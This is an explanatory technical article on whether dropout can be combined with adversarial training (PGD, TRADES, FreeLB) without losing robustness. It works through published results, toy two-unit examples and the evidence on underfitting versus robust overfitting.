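# Dropout and Adversarial Training: Can Robust Neural Networks Be Regularised Without Losing Robustness?

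## What do dropout and adversarial training each do?

A neural network that classifies images is made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the output on. The last layer produces a probability for every possible label. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Trained networks are often very accurate on ordinary pictures, but they have two well-known weaknesses. They do better on the pictures in their training set than on new ones, and anyone with access to the weights can usually change a network's answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person would still label it the same way.

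Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training and is a standard way to reduce a network's drop in accuracy on new pictures. Adversarial training uses deliberately altered pictures to make the network harder to fool. Most people who train adversarially leave out dropout, largely because they think a network with such a hard task has no capacity to spare.

### One small attack

The simplest case is logistic regression, which amounts to a neural network with a single unit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of digits. The classifier multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one digit if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. It got 1.6%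 of ordinary images wrong.

An attacker who can change every pixel by at most ε lowers the total most by subtracting ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adding ε to each pixel with a negative one. If the weights have an average size of m and there are n pixels, the total falls by ε·m·n. Each change is small, but all 784 push the total down, whereas random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. With ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the classifier got 99% of the altered digits wrong. Changes of this size are visible, but MNIST pixels are close to being either ink or no ink, and people can read the altered digits easily.

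An input altered in this way is an *adversarial example*, and ε is the *perturbation radius*, here the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm of the change). *Clean accuracy*, which was 98.4% for the 3s and 7s, is the share of unaltered images that a classifier gets right. *Robust accuracy*, which was 1%, is the share it gets right under a stated attack and radius.

It matters which attack. For a logistic regression the recipe above gives the worst possible alteration, so 1% is the true figure. For a deep network there is usually no way to be sure of having found the worst alteration, and a robust accuracy is then only an upper bound. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran attacks of different strength on one network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. A one-step attack left the network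 with 56.1% accuracy, a seven-step attack with 50.0% and a twenty-step attack with 45.8%. The network was the same each time. (Later work often reports AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, for this reason.)

### Overfitting, underfitting and two gaps

A network *overfits* when it fits chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data. It *underfits* when it cannot fit even the training set well. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of each on MNIST. A small network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 units made no errors on the training images but misclassified 1.64% of the test images. A linear classifier with a very heavy penalty on large weights misclassified 21.2% of the training images and 20% of the test images.

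The *generalisation gap* is training accuracy minus test accuracy. It is 1.64 percentage points for the small network and slightly below zero for the linear classifier, so a small gap is not a good sign by itself.

Anyone who cares about attacks has to measure the gap both with and without them. The clean gap compares unaltered training images with unaltered test images, and the robust gap compares attacked training images with attacked test images. The two gaps need not change together. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy can fall on test images while it still rises on training images, which researchers call *robust overfitting*.

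*Regularisation* is any change to training meant to improve results on new data rather than on the training set. The classic example is weight decay, which penalises large weights. Regularisation helps a network that overfits, but too much of it produces something like the linear classifier above.

### Dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout as a regulariser. In its usual modern form it works as follows. At every training step, and for every unit in the layers concerned, the program draws a random number m, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. A unit whose output would have been h then outputs

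m · h / (1 − p)

The probability p is the *drop rate*. With p = 0.5 and h = 3, the unit outputs 0 half of the time and 6 the other half. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average at 3, so the next layer receives, on average, as much signal as it would without dropout. The pattern of zeros and ones in a single pass is the *dropout mask*, and the weight update for that step runs only through the units the mask kept. At test time there is no mask or rescaling, so every unit outputs h.

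PyTorch's *Dropout*, the documentation page for the dropout layer in a widely used programming library, gives this definition. Hinton and colleagues had put the correction at the other end, with no rescaling in training and all outgoing weights halved at test time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, note that both forms have the same effect, given suitable learning rates and starting weights. (Their p is the probability of *keeping* a unit, the reverse of the PyTorch convention.)

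One of the two usual explanations of why dropout helps is that it reduces *co-adaptation*. In ordinary training, a unit can end up useful only in combination with particular other units whose mistakes it corrects, and these combinations tend to fail on new data. Because dropout can remove any unit, each has to be useful in many different contexts. Srivastava and colleagues looked for this effect by training two autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input, with 256 hidden units each, one with dropout and one without. Both reconstructed MNIST digits about equally well, but the individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout and showed no recognisable pattern in the other. This evidence is suggestive, though it rests on looking at pictures of what the units had learned.

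The other explanation is that dropout approximates averaging the predictions of many different networks, which nearly always improves on a single one. A network with n droppable units contains 2ⁿ *thinned* networks, one for every possible mask, all sharing the same weights. Each training image trains one of them, and almost all are never sampled. At test time, the full network approximates their average in one pass. Hinton and colleagues point out that with one hidden layer and a softmax output (the usual function for turning scores into probabilities), the result is exact if the average is a geometric mean. For deeper networks it is an approximation, and apparently a good one. Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks per test image to match the single pass, and adding more helped very little.

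Before dropout, the best published result on MNIST for a plain network was 160 errors in 10,000 test images. Dropping half of the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. In a network of fixed size, Srivastava and colleagues found that the test error was flat for drop rates between 0.2 and 0.6. At higher rates it rose, and the training error was also high, so the network was underfitting. The amount of data mattered more. With only 100 or 500 training images, dropout gave no improvement. The gain grew with the size of the training set up to a point, then shrank once there was so much data that overfitting was no longer a problem.

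### Adversarial training with PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this expression, x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, L the loss, and E the average over all images. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed alteration that most increases this particular network's loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by making the average of that loss as small as possible.

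The inner maximum has no exact solution for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within ε of the image and repeats the following step:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8 and a step size of α = 2, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, so it can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and its current value is 107. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. If the sign is positive, the pixel goes up by 2 to 109, which is outside the permitted range, so the projection Π puts it back to 108. If the sign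 is negative, the pixel goes down to 105, and Π leaves it unchanged.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced earlier, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. For logistic regression, it is exactly the attack on the 3s and 7s.

*PGD training* runs the attack on each batch of training images, using the current weights (seven steps for CIFAR-10), and then updates the weights on the altered images as in ordinary training. This needs justification because the altered images depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies it for smooth functions and exact maxima. Real networks meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss on attacked training images falls steadily. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with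 PGD training, which also gave it 45.8% robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD.

### TRADES

PGD training as Mądry and colleagues set it up has no separate term for unaltered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method that does. They split the robust error into the images that the classifier gets wrong anyway and the images that it gets right, but which lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that some allowed alteration can flip the label. Their method, TRADES, minimises a loss with a term for each part:

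L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's predicted probabilities, and L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The other term is a penalty that grows as the prediction for the altered copy x′ moves away from the prediction for x. The penalty does not use the correct label, so a network that makes the same wrong prediction for both images can still have a low penalty. PGD again generates x′, this time by increasing the penalty. Because the gradient of the penalty is zero at x, the attack has to start from x plus a tiny random displacement.

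The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the penalty counts. They trained a ResNet-18, a common medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with twenty-step PGD. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

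Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy by about 5. So if someone adds dropout to TRADES and clean accuracy rises, a smaller β would have raised it too.

### The first experiments with both

The question of combining dropout with adversarial training is about as old as adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", compared the two as alternatives. Their small MNIST network had a test error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. The error fell below 1.2% with weight decay, no dropout, and a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples in the training data. The attack used an optimisation procedure that required too much computation for larger experiments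 of this kind to be practical.

FGSM needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training. They presented this as a form of regularisation, which can be illustrated with logistic regression. For an input x with label y of +1 or −1, a classifier with weights w and constant b is right when y(w·x + b) is positive. The worst attack lowers this quantity by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training against the attack therefore discourages large weights, much as an explicit penalty would, but the effect can fade once the classifier is confident enough. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that adversarial training will worsen underfitting in a model that already underfits.

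Their main experiment used dropout to train a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Adding adversarial training, with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM images, reduced test error on clean MNIST images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors in 10,000 images. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, and its test error was 1.14%. When they trained it adversarially and used the error on attacked validation images to decide how long to train, test error averaged 0.782% over five runs. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

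That last figure needs some caution because it comes from a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no resistance to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that dropout alone does not make a network significantly less vulnerable. Explicit averaging hardly helped either, as an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still got 91.1% of FGSM examples wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues did show that adversarial training lowers the clean error of a network that already has dropout. They did not report a run with adversarial training and no dropout, which is needed to tell whether dropout improves a network that already has adversarial training.

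## Why is dropout usually left out of adversarial training?

Goodfellow and colleagues used dropout in the network they trained adversarially. Later researchers mostly left it out, at least for images, and seldom explained why. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for language models, notes that the two are usually not combined but gives no reason. Most explanations are therefore inferences from what researchers did. The best-supported explanation is that image researchers adopted network designs in which dropout is off by default. Another is that dropout changes the network at random between steps of the attack, which makes the attack less effective, though there are workarounds.

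### Does adversarial training leave no room for dropout?

The mathematics of PGD training and TRADES does not rule out dropout. Both methods minimise an average over images, and dropout only adds an average over masks. Zhang and colleagues do not mention dropout when they derive the TRADES loss from an upper bound on the robust error, but the bound holds for practically any scoring function, whether or not it was trained with dropout.

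Their code gives no reason either. The README file that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (the same group) published with it explains the settings for the TRADES loss, which are the step size, ε, the number of attack steps, β and the distance measure, but do not include a drop rate. The README also describes the small MNIST network, which has four convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the image) and three fully connected ones, but does not specify whether any of them has dropout. Anyone reusing that network would need to check its definition first, since a dropout layer would make the MNIST results a test of TRADES with dropout.

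The usual explanation is that an adversarially trained network lacks the capacity to take any more regularisation. This inference can draw on Goodfellow and colleagues' warning about underfitting and on Mądry and colleagues' finding that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. But it depends on whether adversarially trained networks really underfit, and robust overfitting gives some reason to doubt that they do.

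Researchers who train adversarially clearly do not avoid regularisation in general. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists the training settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10, and all 21 use weight decay. More weight decay can even improve robustness. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in PGD training of a large image network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.4% to 52.2%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. Their table has columns for the learning rate, length of training, batch size, weight decay, early stopping and warm-up, but none for dropout, which suggests that people did not expect drop rates to differ between methods.

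Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) describe a similar habit in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They say that robustness research had produced many new loss functions but still used network designs, optimisation methods and generalisation tools developed for clean accuracy. They added dropout to robust training and reported better generalisation. Other exceptions include Vivek and Babu's *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, which makes dropout a central part of a single-step method. These exceptions suggest that dropout and adversarial training are not plainly incompatible.

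### Networks that come with dropout switched off

Most image networks in this field use *batch normalisation*. During training, a batch normalisation layer takes each signal, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its spread. At test time, the layer uses averages stored during training. Batch normalisation is mainly meant to make deep networks easier to train, but it also has a mild regularising effect, because the output for one image depends slightly on which other images are in the batch. Partly for this reason, many designs with batch normalisation leave out dropout even in ordinary training.

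*Friendly Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a variant of PGD training that stops the attack soon after the network misclassifies the image. Its code offers a wide residual network, a large design common in this field, with batch normalisation throughout and an optional dropout layer between the two convolutions of each block. The drop rate defaults to 0, which makes the program skip the dropout layer. The program prints the drop rate as part of the network's name, but the README commands for reproducing the CIFAR-10 results set only ε and not the drop rate. A user who follows them therefore trains without dropout and never has to decide whether to use it.

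Two of the other networks in the same code have no such option. One is a small network with batch normalisation after every convolution. The other is a version of VGG, an older design that originally had dropout in its large fully connected layers. This version has batch normalisation, a single final layer and no dropout.

Dropout can also interfere with batch normalisation. It preserves the average of a signal but increases its variance. For example, a unit that outputs 0 or 6 instead of a steady 3 has a variance of 9 instead of 0. A later batch normalisation layer includes this extra variance in the value it stores, which is then too large at test time, when dropout is turned off. This may harm any network with batch normalisation, with or without adversarial training, so it can explain why people designed networks without dropout but not why adversarial training in particular should exclude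 it.

### Attacking a network that keeps changing

The difficulty specific to adversarial training comes from PGD. Each step of the attack is reliable only if the next step uses the same network, but ordinary dropout draws a new mask for every forward pass.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this goes wrong. The input is a single number x, the hidden units output 3x and −2x, and the score is their sum. The full network's score is therefore x, with a slope of 1. The drop rate is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the attacker wants a lower score. Dropout doubles the output of every unit that it keeps, which gives four equally likely thinned networks:

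| Units kept | Score | Best attack | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x | Lower x by 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Only 3x | 6x | Lower x by 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Only −2x | −4x | Raise x by 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | None has any effect | 0 |

Suppose the attacker computes the gradient under the mask that keeps only −2x. The slope is −4, so the attacker raises x by 0.1 to lower the score. If the next pass keeps only 3x, the slope is 6 and the score rises by 0.6. The training example is then easier than the unaltered input, even though the trainer counts it as an attack.

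Fresh masks weaken the attack but need not make it useless, because not every pair of masks is this unlucky. Suppose the attacker takes a single step of 0.1 and the weight update then uses a new mask. Half of the masks lead the attacker to lower x, a quarter lead the attacker to raise it, and the last quarter give a zero gradient and leave x unchanged. On average, x falls by 0.025. The four slopes average 1, so the score also falls by 0.025 on average, a quarter of what the same ε achieves against the full network. More steps strengthen the attack because the attacker lowers x twice as often as he raises it. With a long series of steps of 0.025 each, the average fall in x settles at about 0.075.

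### One mask for the whole attack

Zhu and colleagues had to deal with this problem because they worked on language models. RoBERTa, the main model in their experiments, already used dropout during *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a general language model to a particular task.

A language model turns every word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. FreeLB perturbs the embeddings of the input sentence because, unlike letters, they can change by small amounts. It limits the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), whereas PGD on images usually limits the largest single change. Otherwise the attack is much like PGD. In each of K steps, the same backward pass computes the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights, so the weight gradients take almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages the K weight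 gradients and updates the weights once at the end.

With fresh masks, the perturbation after step t comes from a gradient under the mask of the step before, and the next pass applies it to a network with a different mask. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a flaw they see in an earlier method, FreeAT, which updates the weights after every step of the attack. The perturbation there is always a little out of date because it comes from the previous weights. They propose to draw a single mask m for each batch and to keep it through all K steps. The loss that they minimise is then

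min over θ of E over (x, y) and m of [ (1/K) · Σₜ max over δₜ of L(f with mask m, x + δₜ, y) ]

Here x stands for the embeddings, and δₜ must be reachable in t steps and stay within ε. The average over masks is outside the maximum, so the attack is computed separately for each thinned network. Each update estimates that average with one random mask, as in ordinary dropout.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa in three ways on three language tasks: RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) and MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?). FreeLB used three steps. The scores are medians of five runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviations are in brackets:

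| Task | No adversarial training | FreeLB, fresh masks | FreeLB, one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 (1.67) | 87.14 (1.29) | 88.13 (1.21) |
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.30) | 69.31 (1.16) | 71.12 (0.90) |
| MRPC | 90.69 (0.54) | 90.93 (0.66) | 91.42 (0.72) |

Keeping one mask gave the best score on all three tasks. It beat fresh masks by 1.8 points on CoLA, 1.0 on RTE and 0.5 on MRPC, but with five runs each, only the CoLA gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. FreeLB with fresh masks also beat ordinary fine-tuning on every task, which is roughly what we would expect from the two-unit network.

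The ablation does not show whether mask reuse makes a network more robust, because all of its scores are for unaltered sentences. Zhu and colleagues measured how much an attack on the embeddings could raise the loss for ordinary fine-tuning, PGD and FreeLB, but they did not use this measure to compare FreeLB with and without mask reuse. The result also may not carry over to images. They point out that adversarial training tends to improve clean scores in language tasks but can lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as 10%.

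### Three ways to combine them

Keeping one mask removes the mismatch between steps, but it also changes how strong the attack is. In the two-unit network, an attacker who treats each mask separately lowers the score by 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 or 0, an average of 0.3. An attacker who must use the same perturbation for all four masks does best by lowering x by 0.1. This lowers the score by 0.2 and 0.6 under two of the masks, raises it by 0.4 under another and has no effect under the last, for an average fall of 0.1. The full network, which a real attacker will face because dropout is off at test time, also loses 0.1.

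The inequality holds for any network. Choosing a new perturbation for every mask does at least as much damage on average as choosing one for all of them, because the attacker can always reuse the same one. Holding one mask fixed during each attack therefore trains the network against attacks at least as strong as those it will face in use. This may make training more effective, or it may waste capacity on thinned networks that nobody will deploy, and the two-unit example doesn't show which.

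A simple alternative is to switch dropout off while computing the attack and on again for the weight update. The three options compare as follows in the two-unit network, with a single attack step of 0.1:

| Implementation | Network under attack | Network in the weight update | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh masks | A random thinned network | Another random thinned network | 0.025 |
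| One fixed mask | A random thinned network | The same thinned network | 0.3 |
| Dropout off for the attack | The full network | A random thinned network | 0.1 |

Turning dropout off only for the attack still leaves a mismatch, because the perturbation is computed for the full network and may be harmless or even helpful to a thinned one (the score rises by 0.4 under the slope of −4). But the attack's gradients are free of mask noise, and the attack targets the network that people will use. For image classifiers, this seems the most natural choice. It does not suit FreeLB, which takes its weight gradients from the same passes as the attack, so dropout would be off for the weights as well unless an extra pass were added. Zhu and colleagues did not include this option in their ablation.

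In practice, whether dropout is active during the attack often depends on a single line of code, which puts a PyTorch network in training or evaluation mode. Training mode switches on dropout, with a new mask for every pass, and makes batch normalisation use the current batch. Evaluation mode switches dropout off and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages. Pang and colleagues found that the TRADES code generates its attacks with batch normalisation in evaluation mode, whereas the PGD training code that they took as their default uses training mode. If each program sets the mode for the whole network, as is normal, adding the same dropout layer to both would give an attack with fresh masks in the PGD code and an attack without dropout in the TRADES code. Keeping the same mask across passes takes more work in either program, because the standard dropout layer has no setting for it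 and the programmer has to store the mask or reset the random number generator before each pass.

The shared switch can also distort measurements of dropout's effect. Pang and colleagues compared the two modes of batch normalisation during the attack on six network designs. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most about a third of a point. If adding dropout also means moving the attack to evaluation mode to avoid noisy gradients, a gain of a point or more in clean accuracy may have nothing to do with dropout, so the baseline without dropout needs to use the same mode.

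### Masks in the TRADES penalty

Dropout causes a further problem in TRADES, even if it is off during the attack. The version in *Friendly Adversarial Training* computes the two predictions for the penalty in separate passes, with the network in training mode. This is harmless at the default drop rate of 0, but at any higher rate the two passes would have different dropout masks.

The penalty in that code is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without dropout, an unaltered copy of the input gives the same prediction as the original, so the penalty is zero. With two masks, the predictions can differ, so the penalty can be positive even when the input is unaltered. In the two-unit network at x = 1, the mask that keeps both units gives a score of 2, and the mask that drops both gives 0. The logistic function turns these scores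 into probabilities of 88% and 50%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.33. With β = 6, the default in that code, the penalty adds 2.0 to the loss. By comparison, the ordinary loss for the 88% prediction, if it is correct, is only 0.13.

An example with two units exaggerates the effect. In a layer with hundreds of units, the random changes partly cancel, and two thinned networks will usually agree much more closely. But the penalty still measures sensitivity to the mask as well as to the perturbation, so training can lower it by making the thinned networks agree without making any of them more robust. The meaning of β also changes, because it now partly weights disagreement between masks. Using different masks for the two predictions within the attack would also make its first step worse. The gradient of the penalty at the clean image would generally no longer be zero, and it would point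 in the direction in which the disagreement between the masks grows fastest.

If both passes use the same dropout mask, identical inputs give identical predictions, so the penalty again measures only the effect of the perturbation, though for a thinned network rather than the full one.

Disagreement between masks is not necessarily a bad thing to penalise, however. R-Drop, which Liang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021 for ordinary training, does it on purpose. Each training example goes through the network twice with different masks, which gives two predictions P₁ and P₂, and the loss is

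−log P₁(y) − log P₂(y) + α · ½ · [ KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) + KL(P₂ ‖ P₁) ]

The first two terms are the ordinary loss for each pass. The remaining terms, weighted by α, penalise disagreement between the two passes in both directions. This is meant to reduce a mismatch in dropout, which trains thinned networks but uses the full network at test time. If the thinned networks all produce similar outputs, the full network's output should be close to theirs.

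TRADES with mismatched masks therefore includes something like R-Drop by accident. However, R-Drop feeds the *same* input through both passes and has its own weight, while the accidental version shares β with the robustness penalty. If dropout improves TRADES, the cause could be the dropout itself or the extra pressure on thinned networks to agree, and a run with one mask for both passes would help to distinguish them. Anyone who wants both effects can use one mask for the TRADES penalty, add R-Drop as a separate term, and tune α and β independently.

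## Do adversarially trained networks underfit or overfit?

The usual case against dropout is based on the assumption that adversarially trained networks underfit, but researchers use that word for three different problems. A network may get many of its training images wrong, it may get fewer clean test images right than it would after ordinary training, or the attacks used in training may have become too weak to make it robust. Only the first is underfitting in the usual sense, and it is also the only one that clearly counts against dropout, because dropout tends to make a training set harder to fit.

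The training error has to include errors on attacked training images, since a network can fit the clean images almost perfectly and still misclassify many of the attacked ones.

### Networks that are too small

Some networks are too small for PGD training. Mądry and colleagues found that their low-capacity networks either learned nothing useful from PGD examples or gained a little robustness but lost clean accuracy.

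Li and Li (2023), in *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ran a similar experiment and reported accuracy on the attacked training images too. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, they started with a convolutional network that had one filter in its first layer, two in its second and 32 hidden units after that. They multiplied these numbers by 4, 8, 12 and 16. At the three smallest sizes, PGD training produced a network that gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced an accurate classifier. Raising the multiplier to 12 increased accuracy on attacked training images from 11.7% to 99.3%.

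Such a sudden jump is a little odd if the only problem is a shortage of capacity. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that weights that would make a small network robust often exist, but training with a constant ε fails to find them. For example, pruning a large network, which means deleting some of its weights, can produce a small robust one. The paper recommends starting with a small ε and raising it gradually. Some networks that look too small may therefore only be hard to train, though dropout seems unlikely to help with that either.

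On CIFAR-10, the effect of size was more gradual. Li and Li trained a 34-layer wide residual network at four widths for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with ε = 8/255:

| Width factor | Clean test accuracy | Attacked training accuracy | Attacked test accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.56% | 64.19% | 43.39% | 20.80 |
| 2 | 84.92% | 79.82% | 43.74% | 36.08 |
| 5 | 85.83% | 97.37% | 46.25% | 51.12 |
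| 10 | 86.05% | 99.57% | 50.08% | 49.49 |

The narrowest network underfits, since it misclassifies more than a third of the attacked training images. But doubling its width adds almost 16 points on attacked training images and less than half a point on attacked test images, so hardly any of the improvement carries over to new data. Going from a width of 5 to 10 raises robust test accuracy by almost 4 points, even though the width-5 network already fitted 97% of the attacked training images. A larger network can therefore be more robust even when the smaller one did not underfit.

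This makes it harder to interpret *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which reports experiments on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks from half to twice the normal size were each trained with and without adversarial examples. A medium-sized network was the most robust of those trained without adversarial examples, whereas robustness kept rising with size when they were included. At twice the normal size, the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate on one-step adversarial examples as on clean images. Robustness to multi-step attacks also rose with size, with some exceptions. These results are good evidence that adversarial training benefits from more capacity, but weak evidence that the normal-sized network underfitted, because robustness on new images can rise with size whether or not a network underfits.

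### Networks that fit nearly everything

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and both generalisation gaps for several training methods, with a ten-step PGD attack. The table below covers their runs without dropout. Its attacked training accuracy is the sum of the attacked test accuracy and the robust gap. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

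| Dataset and method | Clean training | Clean test | Attacked training | Attacked test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| SVHN, PGD training | 96.79% | 91.68% | 79.91% | 54.17% |
| Restricted ImageNet, PGD training | 96.22% | 90.33% | 90.48% | 82.25% |
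| MNIST, smaller network, PGD training | 99.98% | 99.31% | 99.88% | 97.21% |
| MNIST, smaller network, TRADES (β = 6) | 97.50% | 97.54% | 94.05% | 93.68% |

PGD training on CIFAR-10 produces a network that overfits, although people sometimes describe its low clean test accuracy as underfitting. That accuracy is about 10 points lower than with ordinary training, but the network classifies 99.84% of the clean training images correctly. The gap between its training and test accuracy is 16.33 points on clean images, compared with 6.19 for ordinary training, and 49.94 points on adversarial images. The low clean test accuracy is therefore a reason to try regularisation.

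The last row looks like real underfitting. The smaller MNIST network does no better on clean training images than on clean test images, and its robust gap is only 0.37 points. However, PGD training fits the same network to nearly all of the images, clean and attacked, so the network isn't too small for adversarial training in general. The likely cause is β, the weight of the TRADES penalty. Lowering β from 6 to 3 improved the network's test accuracy on both clean images (to 98.96%) and attacked ones (to 96.66%). A larger network with β = 6 did better still, at 99.59% and 98.73%. Anyone using the small network should lower β or enlarge the network before considering dropout.

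On SVHN, the network both underfits and overfits. It misclassifies a fifth of the attacked training images, and its accuracy is another 26 percentage points lower on attacked test images. It is hard to guess from these numbers alone whether more regularisation would help.

### Accuracy that falls late in training

A large gap alone does not show that longer training is harmful. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tested for this by measuring test error throughout training. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network with PGD for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. The error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling.

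They found this robust overfitting on all four datasets they tried. The results for ℓ∞ attacks are below. "Best" is the epoch with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | ε | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
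| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

With extra training, clean error fell slightly on the first three datasets, but robust error rose by 7 or 8 points. Someone who measured only clean error would have concluded that the extra training helped.

The "best" epoch is the one with the lowest robust error on the test set. That error may be low partly by chance, which could exaggerate the rise, though probably only slightly. When Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network and used 1,000 images held out from the training set to choose when to stop, its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best epoch.

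The ImageNet result is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training an existing robust network, whose robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7% and then rose. The final errors varied from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, and clean error rose too. Unstable training may therefore explain part of the increase.

Robust overfitting also occurs outside PGD training with ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the robust error of TRADES rose from a best of 45.0% to 50.6% at the end of training, and the error of PGD training with ℓ2 attacks rose from 28.4% to 31.1%. Rice and colleagues found that widening a wide residual network lowered its best robust error but did not prevent overfitting, since the final error was significantly higher than the best at every width they tried.

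This affects how we should read comparisons between methods. The published robust error for TRADES on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, came from a network saved early in training. When Rice and colleagues also took the best epoch of PGD training, with the same architecture and twenty-step attack, its error was slightly lower, at 42.3%, although TRADES had looked like a big improvement over PGD training.

### Have the training attacks become too weak?

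Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, argue that the fall in robustness is mainly a kind of underfitting, but they mean underfitting by the attack, not the network. They compare the attack's perturbation δ̂ with the worst allowed one:

G = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x + δ̂, y)

Training changes the weights to lower the loss on x + δ̂. This loss can fall because the network becomes robust, in which case the worst-case loss falls too, or because the attack no longer finds harmful perturbations that still exist. In the second case, the training loss falls while G grows, and nothing in ordinary adversarial training counteracts that growth.

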